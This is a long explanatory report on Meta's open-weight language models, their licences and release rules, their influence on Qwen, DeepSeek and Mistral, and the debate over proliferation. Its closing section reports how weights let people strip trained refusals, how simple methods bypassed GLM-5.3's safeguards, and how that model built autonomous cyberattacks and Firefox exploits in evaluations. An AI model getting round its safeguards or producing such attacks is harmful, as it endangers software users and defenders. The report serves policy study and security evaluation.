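# Meta's influence on open-weight AI models and the debate over their spread

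## What Meta has released and on what terms

Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, became the best-known publisher of freely downloadable language models in 2023. Its Llama family cost nothing to use, and companies, universities and hobbyists built thousands of other models on it. In April 2026 Meta changed course with Muse Spark, which outsiders could use only through Meta. In August and October 2026 it published models again but withheld its strongest one. Critics hold that publishing models sped the spread of dangerous capabilities. Defenders answer that it helped safety research and prevented a few firms from controlling AI. Both arguments depend on which models Meta published, when, and under what conditions, and people often blur these details.

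### What a published model is

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside that function. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training is the expensive part, and it produces a file of weights. Anyone with that file and enough computer memory can run the model without seeing the training data.

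An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data are public. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or a partner, and outsiders use the model by sending text to those servers and getting text back.

People who hold a model's weights can change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, often a small amount, to alter how it behaves, and the result is a derivative model. A hospital might fine-tune a model to use its format for notes, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A closed model's answers are enough for that, but its developer can notice the traffic and cut off the account. Someone with the stronger model's weights can distil it in private, and can copy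 its full set of probabilities at each token instead of only the text.

Nobody can recall published weights. Meta can delete a Llama file from its own page, but copies on other people's disks still work, and their owners can post them again. Releasing a corrected version does not overwrite those copies. Meta's only remaining recourse is legal action against people who break the licence, if it can find them. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can suspend a user, read the logs, add a filter or withdraw the model.

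### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta announced the first Llama model on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, so people could get them without Meta's approval. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but copies kept circulating. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before the release.

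Llama 2 followed in July 2023, with up to 70 billion parameters and a licence that allowed commercial use. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 and also used it to power its Meta AI assistant (Meta, 2024). Llama 3.1 came out three months later, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters. According to Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, Meta trained that version on 15 trillion tokens. The release was the high point of Meta's open strategy because the company was giving away its best model.

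Reviewers widely panned Llama 4, released in April 2025, as a dud (Fortune, 2026). Meta's published benchmark results worsened its reception, because the company had entered a specially tuned version on a popular public leaderboard, where it did better than the version most people could use. Zuckerberg then spent heavily on hiring for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July 2025 he published a letter on "personal superintelligence", writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The Decoder took this to mean that Meta would probably not release its most advanced models.

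On 8 April 2026, Meta's Superintelligence Lab launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the launch as a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg promised the same day that open models would follow in the Muse family.

Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. It is a small model of 30 billion parameters, distilled from Muse Spark and built to work as an agent, meaning that it takes actions with software tools as well as answering questions. Its description now also appears in other people's repositories, including arpecious's *Optime 30B*, which shows how quickly a published model starts to circulate under other names. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported the release and a new essay in which Zuckerberg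 argued that a balance of power is the foundation of safety.

Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, is far larger. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. A small component inside the model selects which parts of the network process each token. All 816 billion parameters must still be in memory, but the computer reads only about 5% of them at each step.

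The model can run on equipment a person could own because it uses only some of its weights for each token. Meta demonstrated it on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model fills 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second. At that speed, reading the active weights takes about 35 milliseconds per token, which is comfortable, while reading every weight would take about two-thirds of a second, which is too slow for ordinary use.

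Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that Meta's release was the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but placed it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models released in the summer. Lambert also thought it was probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already moved on to 1.3. The artwork on Meta's announcement supports this, since its file name includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights".

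Earlier the same week, Meta had introduced Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert ranked behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, spoke of security and performance. So Meta returned to open weights in 2026 but not to its 2024 policy, because the open model it now publishes trails its own best.

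### Why a company would give models away

Zuckerberg set out the business case in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. First, after Meta had spent years building apps for phones whose rules Apple set, he did not want to build its next products on a rival's closed AI. Second, if enough developers used Llama, they would write tools for it and chip makers would tune their hardware to it, so Meta would benefit from work it had not paid for. His precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server designs and, by his account, saved billions of dollars once suppliers standardised on them. Third, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so giving one away cost it little revenue. Zuckerberg also argued that competition was so fierce that no single release would give rivals a lasting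 advantage.

These reasons are not equally strong, and they have not held up equally well over time. Meta needs a good model to be independent, but that model could be closed. Publishing it helps only if the second reason holds and outside work makes the model better or cheaper to run. That is plausibly still the case, since Muse Spark Open launched with support from many independent software projects and with optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA.

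The third reason mostly no longer applies, because Meta now plans a paid business. Developers reach the main Muse Spark through Meta's own service, and *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, describes an auction in which people who want more computing power pay for it. The remark about lasting advantage is also easier to believe about a mid-ranked model than about one near the front. Keeping Wonder closed while opening Spark is what one would expect from a company worried about misuse, and equally from one protecting a product, so observers cannot tell from the choice alone which motive weighed more.

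### The licences

Meta long called Llama "open source", including in the title of *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term, rejected the label soon after Llama 2 appeared. That definition forbids licences to discriminate against any group of users or field of use, but Meta's licence shut out very large companies and banned a list of uses. The Initiative's later definition for AI systems also calls for detailed information about the training data, which Meta did not provide. The label matters because developers take "open source" to mean that they need no further permission. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it called the model "open-weight" instead.

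Meta has released its models under three different sets of terms. Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Llama and Muse Spark Open each have a separate licence that Meta wrote. The table's entry for Muse Spark Open is based on Lambert's summary.

| | Llama 3.1 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Products display "Built with Llama"; names of derivative models begin with "Llama" | Anyone passing the model on keeps the legal notices and marks changed files | Products display "Built with Muse" |
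| Acceptable use | Users accept Meta's list of banned uses | No list of banned uses | Users accept Meta's list of banned uses |
| Large companies | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the release date need Meta's permission | No limit | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate licence |
| Outputs | Developers may train other models on them, if those models take the Llama name | No conditions | The same terms apply to outputs, so their use as training data is legally uncertain |

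Meta has changed its terms on the use of model outputs. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses barred developers from using the models' outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama family. The Llama 3.1 license lifted that ban, which allowed developers to use the 405-billion-parameter model to train other models through distillation. The Muse Spark Open terms are unclear on this point.

The bigger change is in who has to ask Meta for permission. The Llama threshold of 700 million monthly users applied to a handful of giants, and because Meta measured it on the release date, a start-up that later grew past it did not need permission. The new threshold is $20 million in monthly revenue, or $240 million a year, which a great many ordinary companies take in. Lambert reads the clause as counting revenue across a company's entire business, which would include a supermarket chain that adds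 a chatbot to its website. Meta's announcement gives no figure and mentions only "limited commercial terms" under which many developers can use the model for free. Lambert adds that the licence permits internal research and applications, and that other open-weight developers use similar clauses to secure a share of the revenue when cloud companies resell their models. The new clause looks more like a way for Meta to get paid than the Llama clause, which kept Meta's rivals from using its work.

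These terms may not bind users much in practice. Lambert says almost nobody complies with attribution clauses of this kind, and expects many users to ignore the Muse licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant cases. The problem is more serious for acceptable use policies, which may deter a company with lawyers but will hardly stop someone already planning a crime.

### How Meta decides what to withhold

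For the first two years Meta had no public rule for when a model would be too dangerous to publish. In February 2025 it issued one, the Frontier AI Framework, which covered two kinds of catastrophe, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The cyber scenarios included a model that could break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta would rate each model by how much it would help bring about such a scenario. It would release models rated moderate with suitable precautions, withhold those rated high until safeguards had lowered the risk, and stop developing those rated critical.

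A model received the critical rating only if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario. If an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model, Meta had no reason under this rule to hold its own back. The rule amounts to a strict form of what researchers call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models, the internet and existing tools.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it on the day Muse Spark launched, lowered that bar. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, though it still compares each model with similar ones already available. The framework also added a third domain, loss of control. Before release, staff test a version of the model without its safeguards, and two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign a risk level. Staff then add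 safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and the officials either approve the model or ask for more work or further tests. Meta also committed to publishing a preparedness report on every major release, open or closed, with the test results and the reasons for the decision. It said it would update the report after certain changes, such as a move from closed to open release.

Wang, the Chief AI Officer, gives final approval and also leads the effort to build the models. Above Wang, Meta's board of directors has general oversight of product and regulatory compliance, which is much weaker than a vote on each release or on the release criteria. Later in 2026 Meta signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described the accord as including internal and external audits and board-level scrutiny.

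Muse Spark Open was the first large model to go through this process before an open release. Meta evaluated it under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and announced that it had met the thresholds for release. The company had also given it additional safety training, which by Lambert's estimate lowered its score on a widely used index of model ability by one point. According to the model card, the technical description that comes with the weights, the model had to resist misuse by itself because a downloaded copy lacks the filters that screen a closed model's inputs and outputs. Meta recommends in the card that developers add their own filters, but a person running the model at home doesn't have to.

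Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", referred readers to the card for detailed results, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement did not state whether the model had been safe enough to publish before the extra training or only after it. The difference matters because users can try to undo that training by fine-tuning the model, and if they succeed they have something close to the version that Meta tested without safeguards. Users of a closed model cannot do this, so the difference would hardly matter there. Meta also published the weights before the full report, so other people already had copies by the time anyone could check the full evidence. With a closed model, Meta could have acted on any flaw that outside readers found in the report.

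## What usage counts and technical reports show about Llama's influence

People who download a model don't have to report how they use it, so most of what outsiders know about Llama's use comes from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open-weight models. Hugging Face logs file requests, and people who upload a modified model can name the one they started from. These records show roughly when Llama led and when it lost the lead, but much less about what rival developers took from it. The developers' own papers are the better source for that.

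A developer influenced by Llama might reuse its weights, copy its design, rely on software or staff that came out of the project, or publish a model because Meta did. Usage counts are almost entirely a measure of how much the weights are reused.

### Llama's rise and fall in the usage records

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most detailed count, tracking about 1,500 language models. Lambert campaigns for more American open models and so has an interest in showing that China is ahead, but the raw data come from the platforms.

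In these counts, a download is any request to Hugging Face for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. A derivative is any model with more than five downloads whose uploader tagged it as an adaptation of one of the tracked models. Copies that someone has only repackaged to run on home computers don't count. The third measure is each model's share of the tokens that open models process on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models.

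The French company Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023. Meta's share rose from 25% in November 2023 to 44% in August 2024, the month after Llama 3.1 came out, then fell to 11% by February 2026. The share for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

Llama's lead in downloads lasted longer, until September 2025, when Qwen passed it at about 325 million each. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads to Llama's 476.0 million. A delay is to be expected, since people starting a project can switch base models at once, while software that already uses Llama keeps downloading it. In May 2026, Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter chat model still had more total downloads than any other model of its size, at 152.4 million.

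Download counts can overstate or understate use. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, which inflates the totals, especially for small models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from before Llama. Hardly anyone uses it, but a popular program for running language models downloads it automatically as part of its own testing. Conversely, a company that downloads Llama once and copies it to a thousand servers counts as a single download.

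Lambert and Brand also removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later months. This probably overstates recent growth, most of which was Qwen's. In the derivative data, they date Qwen's first lead to June 2024 but attribute that month's jump mostly to spam. Meta then had its best months, so the safer date for Qwen's lead is May 2025. Qwen's share was at least 40% from then on.

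The OpenRouter figures should be read with the most caution. Llama's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to "zero" by August, but OpenRouter supplied data only on each month's ten most-used open models, so "zero" means that no Llama model was among them. Longpre and colleagues examined OpenRouter for their own study and found its range of users and models too limited and skewed towards models that lack a paid service elsewhere. Llama was available on all the big cloud platforms, so OpenRouter probably understates its use.

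Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. Among models created in the year to August 2025, they found that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen had 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's totals, Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek. The two studies cover different sets of models, but repeated automatic requests for Qwen's many small models probably explain part of the difference. Both studies find that Chinese developers overtook American ones in 2025, but the size of Qwen's margin is much less certain.

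### Why Meta's own totals are larger

Meta reported nearly 350 million Llama downloads on Hugging Face alone in August 2024 (*With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI*, 2024), but Lambert and Brand count 323.7 million a year later. Meta's total reached 650 million in December 2024 (*The future of AI*, 2024), a billion in March 2025 (*Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama*, 2025) and 1.2 billion at the end of April (Mezha, *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded 1.2 billion*, 2025). For March 2025, Lambert and Brand count 177 million downloads for all American open models, less than a fifth of what Meta claimed for Llama.

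The late start of Lambert and Brand's series, in November 2023, explains little of the gap between their count and Meta's. Meta said that downloads had grown more than tenfold in the year to August 2024, which leaves at most 35 million for the period before. Removing spikes may account for more of the gap, and so may the treatment of derivatives. Meta's December total covers "Llama and its derivatives", whereas its August post mentions only Llama models. In August, Meta reported about 20 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Going from its August total to 650 million by mid-December would have taken about 80 million a month. Some of that increase may be real growth, but adding other people's fine-tunes or downloads from other platforms would produce the same jump. Meta has not explained its method, so the two counts cannot be fully reconciled. Lambert and Brand apply the same rules to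 Llama and Qwen, so their figures are better for comparing the two.

Company figures for derivative models are also higher than Hugging Face's counts. Meta claimed more than 85,000 Llama derivatives in December 2024. A Hugging Face report from summer 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 for Qwen, 4.7 times as many as for Llama, which would have about 32,000. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives more than 300,000 for Qwen, about double Hugging Face's number from the same summer. Hugging Face's next report put Qwen above 170,000 at the end of November, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

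Qwen's lead over Meta also depends on the kind of derivative counted. An undated Hugging Face table lists 134,553 derivatives for Qwen and 38,818 for Meta, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. But 94,320 of Qwen's are adapters, small files of extra weights that someone trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The gap is much smaller for fine-tuned models, which the table counts separately, with 28,908 for Qwen and 21,056 for Meta.

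### Who gets the credit for a derivative

Early researchers had to guess which models were built from which. *On the Origin of LLMs* (Gao and Gao, 2023) grouped 15,821 models by similarities in their names, which works only if people name their models consistently. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) instead used the parent links that uploaders record to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. In one example, an IBM model has 146 descendants, but only 18 were built directly from it. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its stated parent is on their list, so a model fine-tuned from a little-known fine-tune of Llama may not be counted. Laufer and colleagues can trace such chains, but only where every uploader filled in the link.

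Even when a model's ancestry is clear, researchers have to choose whom to credit for its downloads. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own much larger model, R1. The result, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had 4.6 million downloads by 23 May 2026. All of them go to DeepSeek if researchers count by publisher, or to Meta if they count by ancestry, because the model started from Meta's weights. Longpre and colleagues regard both methods as valid and use each for different analyses. The publisher count better shows whose models people choose, and the ancestry count better shows whose weights they are running.

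The choice can change the results a good deal. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues' data do not place Meta in the ten most-downloaded publishers, but the sixth most-downloaded model is a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 that someone else posted.

### Models built from Llama's weights

Stanford researchers showed how cheaply others could adapt Llama when they released Alpaca in March 2023, less than three weeks after the first Llama. The original Llama followed instructions poorly because Meta had trained it only to continue text. To improve this, the researchers used 175 human-written instructions and answers to prompt an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to produce 52,000 more, at a cost of under $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest Llama, with 7 billion parameters, on the results. Training took three hours on eight high-end chips and cost under $100.

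Those three hours come to 24 chip-hours. Meta had reported using about 82,000 chip-hours, some 3,400 times as many, to originally train the same Llama model, which Stanford was able to use for free.

The Stanford team then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 in a blind test, preferring Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the judges were five of the authors and the test consisted of single requests. Later in 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained this way picked up the stronger model's style but little of its knowledge. They concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation. If so, most of Alpaca's ability came from Llama, and the cheap training method depended on somebody publishing a good base model.

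DeepSeek used a similar recipe with a much stronger teacher. It generated about 800,000 examples with R1's help and fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on them. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the 70-billion-parameter Llama version solved 70.0% of the problems on the first attempt, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version solved 72.6%. The Llama version did slightly better on a set of difficult science questions. By then Llama was one of two usable starting points, and the smaller Qwen model was as good at mathematics.

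Some reuse of Llama never shows up in public records. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a strong model online under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model that the company had trained from Llama 2 to start work with a few early customers. A customer's employee had leaked it. Without the leak, outsiders would have had little reason to think Mistral had ever built on Meta's weights.

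Reuse of weights is the best documented of the four kinds of influence because thousands of uploaders declare it, but the counts are a minimum.

### The design that others copied

Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek trained their best-known models themselves, and those models have no parent link to Llama. Most of what the companies took from Llama was design.

All these models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, each token draws on information from earlier tokens. In the feed-forward step, the layer processes each token separately. Llama's version has three features that often appear in later models.

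- Llama normalises the numbers going into each step. Numbers can grow or shrink as they pass through dozens of layers, which makes training unstable. Llama divides each number in a token's list by the root mean square of the whole list, then multiplies it by a learned constant. Older transformers did their rescaling after each step instead.
- Llama marks word order with rotary position encoding. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying their lists of numbers together, and this comparison ignores order. Rotary encoding turns pairs of numbers through an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at positions *m* and *n*, the effect on the comparison depends only on the distance *m* − *n*, so two words five places apart relate in the same way anywhere in a text.
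- Llama's feed-forward step uses a function called SwiGLU. The layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, passes one through a curve that flattens most negative values towards zero, and multiplies the two together. One list thus controls how much of the other gets through. This takes three weight matrices instead of two, so designers cut the inner width from 4 times the model's width to 8/3 times, which keeps the number of weights the same (3 × 8/3 = 2 × 4).

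Researchers had published all of these techniques between 2019 and 2021, and Meta invented none of them. The Llama paper credits early normalisation to GPT-3, SwiGLU to Google's PaLM and rotary encoding to GPT-Neo. Meta combined them in a way that clearly worked and supplied the weights, so that other developers could check their own code against a known result.

Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says that Qwen adopted Llama's approach and lists the changes, such as extra constants in part of the attention step. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) says that its models' detailed design "largely follows" Llama's, and names the same three features and the same 8/3 width. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model had 95 layers, compared with 80 in the largest Llama 2, and DeepSeek changed how the learning rate fell during training.

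The Chinese start-up 01.AI was less forthcoming about copying Llama. In November 2023, developers noticed that its Yi-34B model had Llama's structure with two components renamed. 01.AI said that it had trained the weights from scratch, and it restored the standard names.

Hugging Face's labels can make it hard to tell models that use Llama's weights from those that only copy its structure. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) classifies 571 of its 1,018 models (56%) as some version of Llama and 232 as Mistral. But 217 of the 571 have only the general label "llama", which in Hugging Face's software describes a model's structure. DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model also has that label, though it contains none of Meta's weights. The sample also isn't representative of what people were using in early 2025, since it includes only ten models labelled Qwen2.

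A developer's own statement is about the best evidence of copying there is. It doesn't prove that Llama was necessary, because PaLM's design was also public and a capable team could have combined the same parts. Llama probably saved these teams some time and several expensive experiments.

DeepSeek moved away from the design within months. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, changed both steps of the layer. A transformer normally stores a large set of numbers for every earlier token in a conversation. DeepSeek compressed these numbers, cutting the memory they needed by 93% compared with its own 67-billion-parameter model. It also split the feed-forward step into many small "experts" and used only 21 billion of the model's 236 billion weights for each token. Meta later used only some of the weights for each token in Muse Spark Open as well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese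 outlet 36Kr that July that copying Llama made sense for a company that wanted a product quickly, but that DeepSeek wanted more fundamental progress and had to study new structures.

Alibaba moved away from Llama's design more gradually. The largest Qwen3 model, from April 2025, also used a mixture-of-experts design, and Qwen3-Next that September replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with a method that needs less computation. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 still kept the rotary encoding, SwiGLU and normalisation used in Llama. By then Meta was also borrowing from other developers. Llama 4 was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts, well over a year after Mistral published an open-weight model that did.

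### Software and staff

Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp in March 2023, a week after the first Llama weights leaked. The program ran Llama on an ordinary MacBook. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to 4 but made it somewhat less accurate. Gerganov had already written the underlying library and used it to run OpenAI's speech recognition model, but Llama gave many more people a reason to use the library and contribute to it.

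The program soon supported other model families and now runs Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models as easily as Meta's. Popular desktop applications such as LM Studio use it. In Longpre and colleagues' data, an account that repackages models for LM Studio had 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any other publisher. Software originally written for Llama therefore now helps to spread Llama's competitors. This is easy to document because the code and its history are public, but nobody can say how much later such tools would have appeared without Llama.

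Former Meta staff took their knowledge of Llama to Mistral. Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-written the first Llama paper at Meta, and *Mistral 7B* (2023) lists four authors who had worked on Llama. The paper describes its model's architecture by how it differs from Llama's. One difference is that each layer attends only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, so long texts take less computation to process.

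Mistral also compared its 7-billion-parameter model with Llama. It reported that the model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark it tried, and the 34-billion-parameter version of the first Llama on mathematics, code and reasoning. On reasoning, the model performed like a Llama 2 more than three times its size, but on factual knowledge it performed like one only 1.9 times its size, probably because a small model has less room to store facts. Mistral ran all these tests itself, including those on the Llama models, which it could do because Meta had published the weights. Publishing them did not cause Meta's staff to leave, and those who left would have taken what they knew to a new company even if Meta had kept Llama closed.

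### Pressure to publish

Whether Meta pushed other companies into publishing models is the hardest of the four to establish, because it is a question about motives. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, cite a leaked 2023 memo in which a Google employee warned that the company had "no moat" against open models and urged it to let outside developers work for it. Google released its Gemma open-weight models in February 2024. The release is consistent with Meta having influenced Google, but the memo was one employee's opinion, and Linåker and colleagues call evidence of this sort largely anecdotal.

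Open-weight language models also existed before Llama. The volunteer group EleutherAI had published them since 2021, and in 2022 the international research project BigScience released BLOOM, whose 176 billion parameters made it larger than any of the first Llama models. Llama performed much better for its size and gave companies an obvious model to beat, but some of them would very likely have published open weights without it.

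OpenAI's return to open weights in August 2025 looks more like a response to DeepSeek than to Llama. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source and needed a new strategy.

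## What tests and incidents show about the spread of dangerous capabilities

Some critics objected to Llama because others could so easily copy and adapt it. In September 2023 a small group protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against "irreversible proliferation", the spread of capabilities to people whom a developer can no longer monitor or cut off. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published that autumn by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, argued that publishing had done more good than harm for most software and AI so far, but that some future models would probably be too dangerous to publish. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has likened publishing large models' weights to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, supports open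 publication of weaker models but thinks companies should not decide alone whether to publish a model that could be used as a weapon.

Their case comes down to four claims:

1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Safeguards do not bind people who hold the weights.
3. Open-weight models soon match closed ones, so dangerous abilities don't stay restricted for long.
4. Meta made this happen sooner.

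Few people dispute that publishing a model's weights is permanent, and the 2023 leak of the first Llama had already shown this. A closed model can still be withdrawn, and Joe Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a case. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off for all its customers worldwide. Meta could not have done the same with Llama, even under a government order, because other people already had copies of the weights.

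The claim about safeguards is also well supported, since people with a model's weights can usually remove its trained refusals at little cost. The two claims about timing need more evidence.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published the most careful measurements in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the capability lag in hacking, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

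AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst, and the hardest usually took a specialist with over ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network of about 20 computers. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours.

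| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Network attack | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of one network run at advertised prices (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | About $46 | $1.19 |

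AISI put the lag at four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lag has probably shrunk, but the comparison rests on only two models and the ranges overlap. AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The simulated network also had no active defenders. AISI may have slightly underrated the open-weight models, though, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found in its own evaluations that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6.

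A lag measured in months doesn't show how much ability open-weight models gain when they catch up. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

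Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and found the extra work inadequate. It had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported for Anthropic that such models were now publicly available. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help. Simple methods got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The Anthropic team also acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the model.

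Other results were more mixed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, combined many tests into one index and placed GLM-5.3 where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore resemble Mythos Preview at building certain attacks but fall short of it across a wider range of work.

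Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. It produced a working attack on all six, in as little as 12 hours and for about $1,000 in computing each time. Setup and trial runs brought the total above $100,000, so a beginner could not have got the same result for $1,000. Attacks on Chrome failed after similar spending. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

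### What a release adds

A model can be very capable and still add little danger if attackers already have something just as good. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a six-part test of marginal risk. Assessors name a specific threat, estimate how serious it is without open models, and list existing defences. They then look for evidence of what open models add, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of this analysis. For the models of the time, they judged the added risk low in automated searches for software flaws but considerable in fake sexual images of real people.

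The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, also relied on marginal risk when it reviewed open weights in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave the models then available unrestricted, monitor the risks, and prepare to act if they grew.

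Neither judgement settles the question for 2026. Before GLM-5.3 was released, attacks like those on Firefox required considerable expertise or access to a restricted model, according to Ament and colleagues. By Kapoor and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 therefore added risk.

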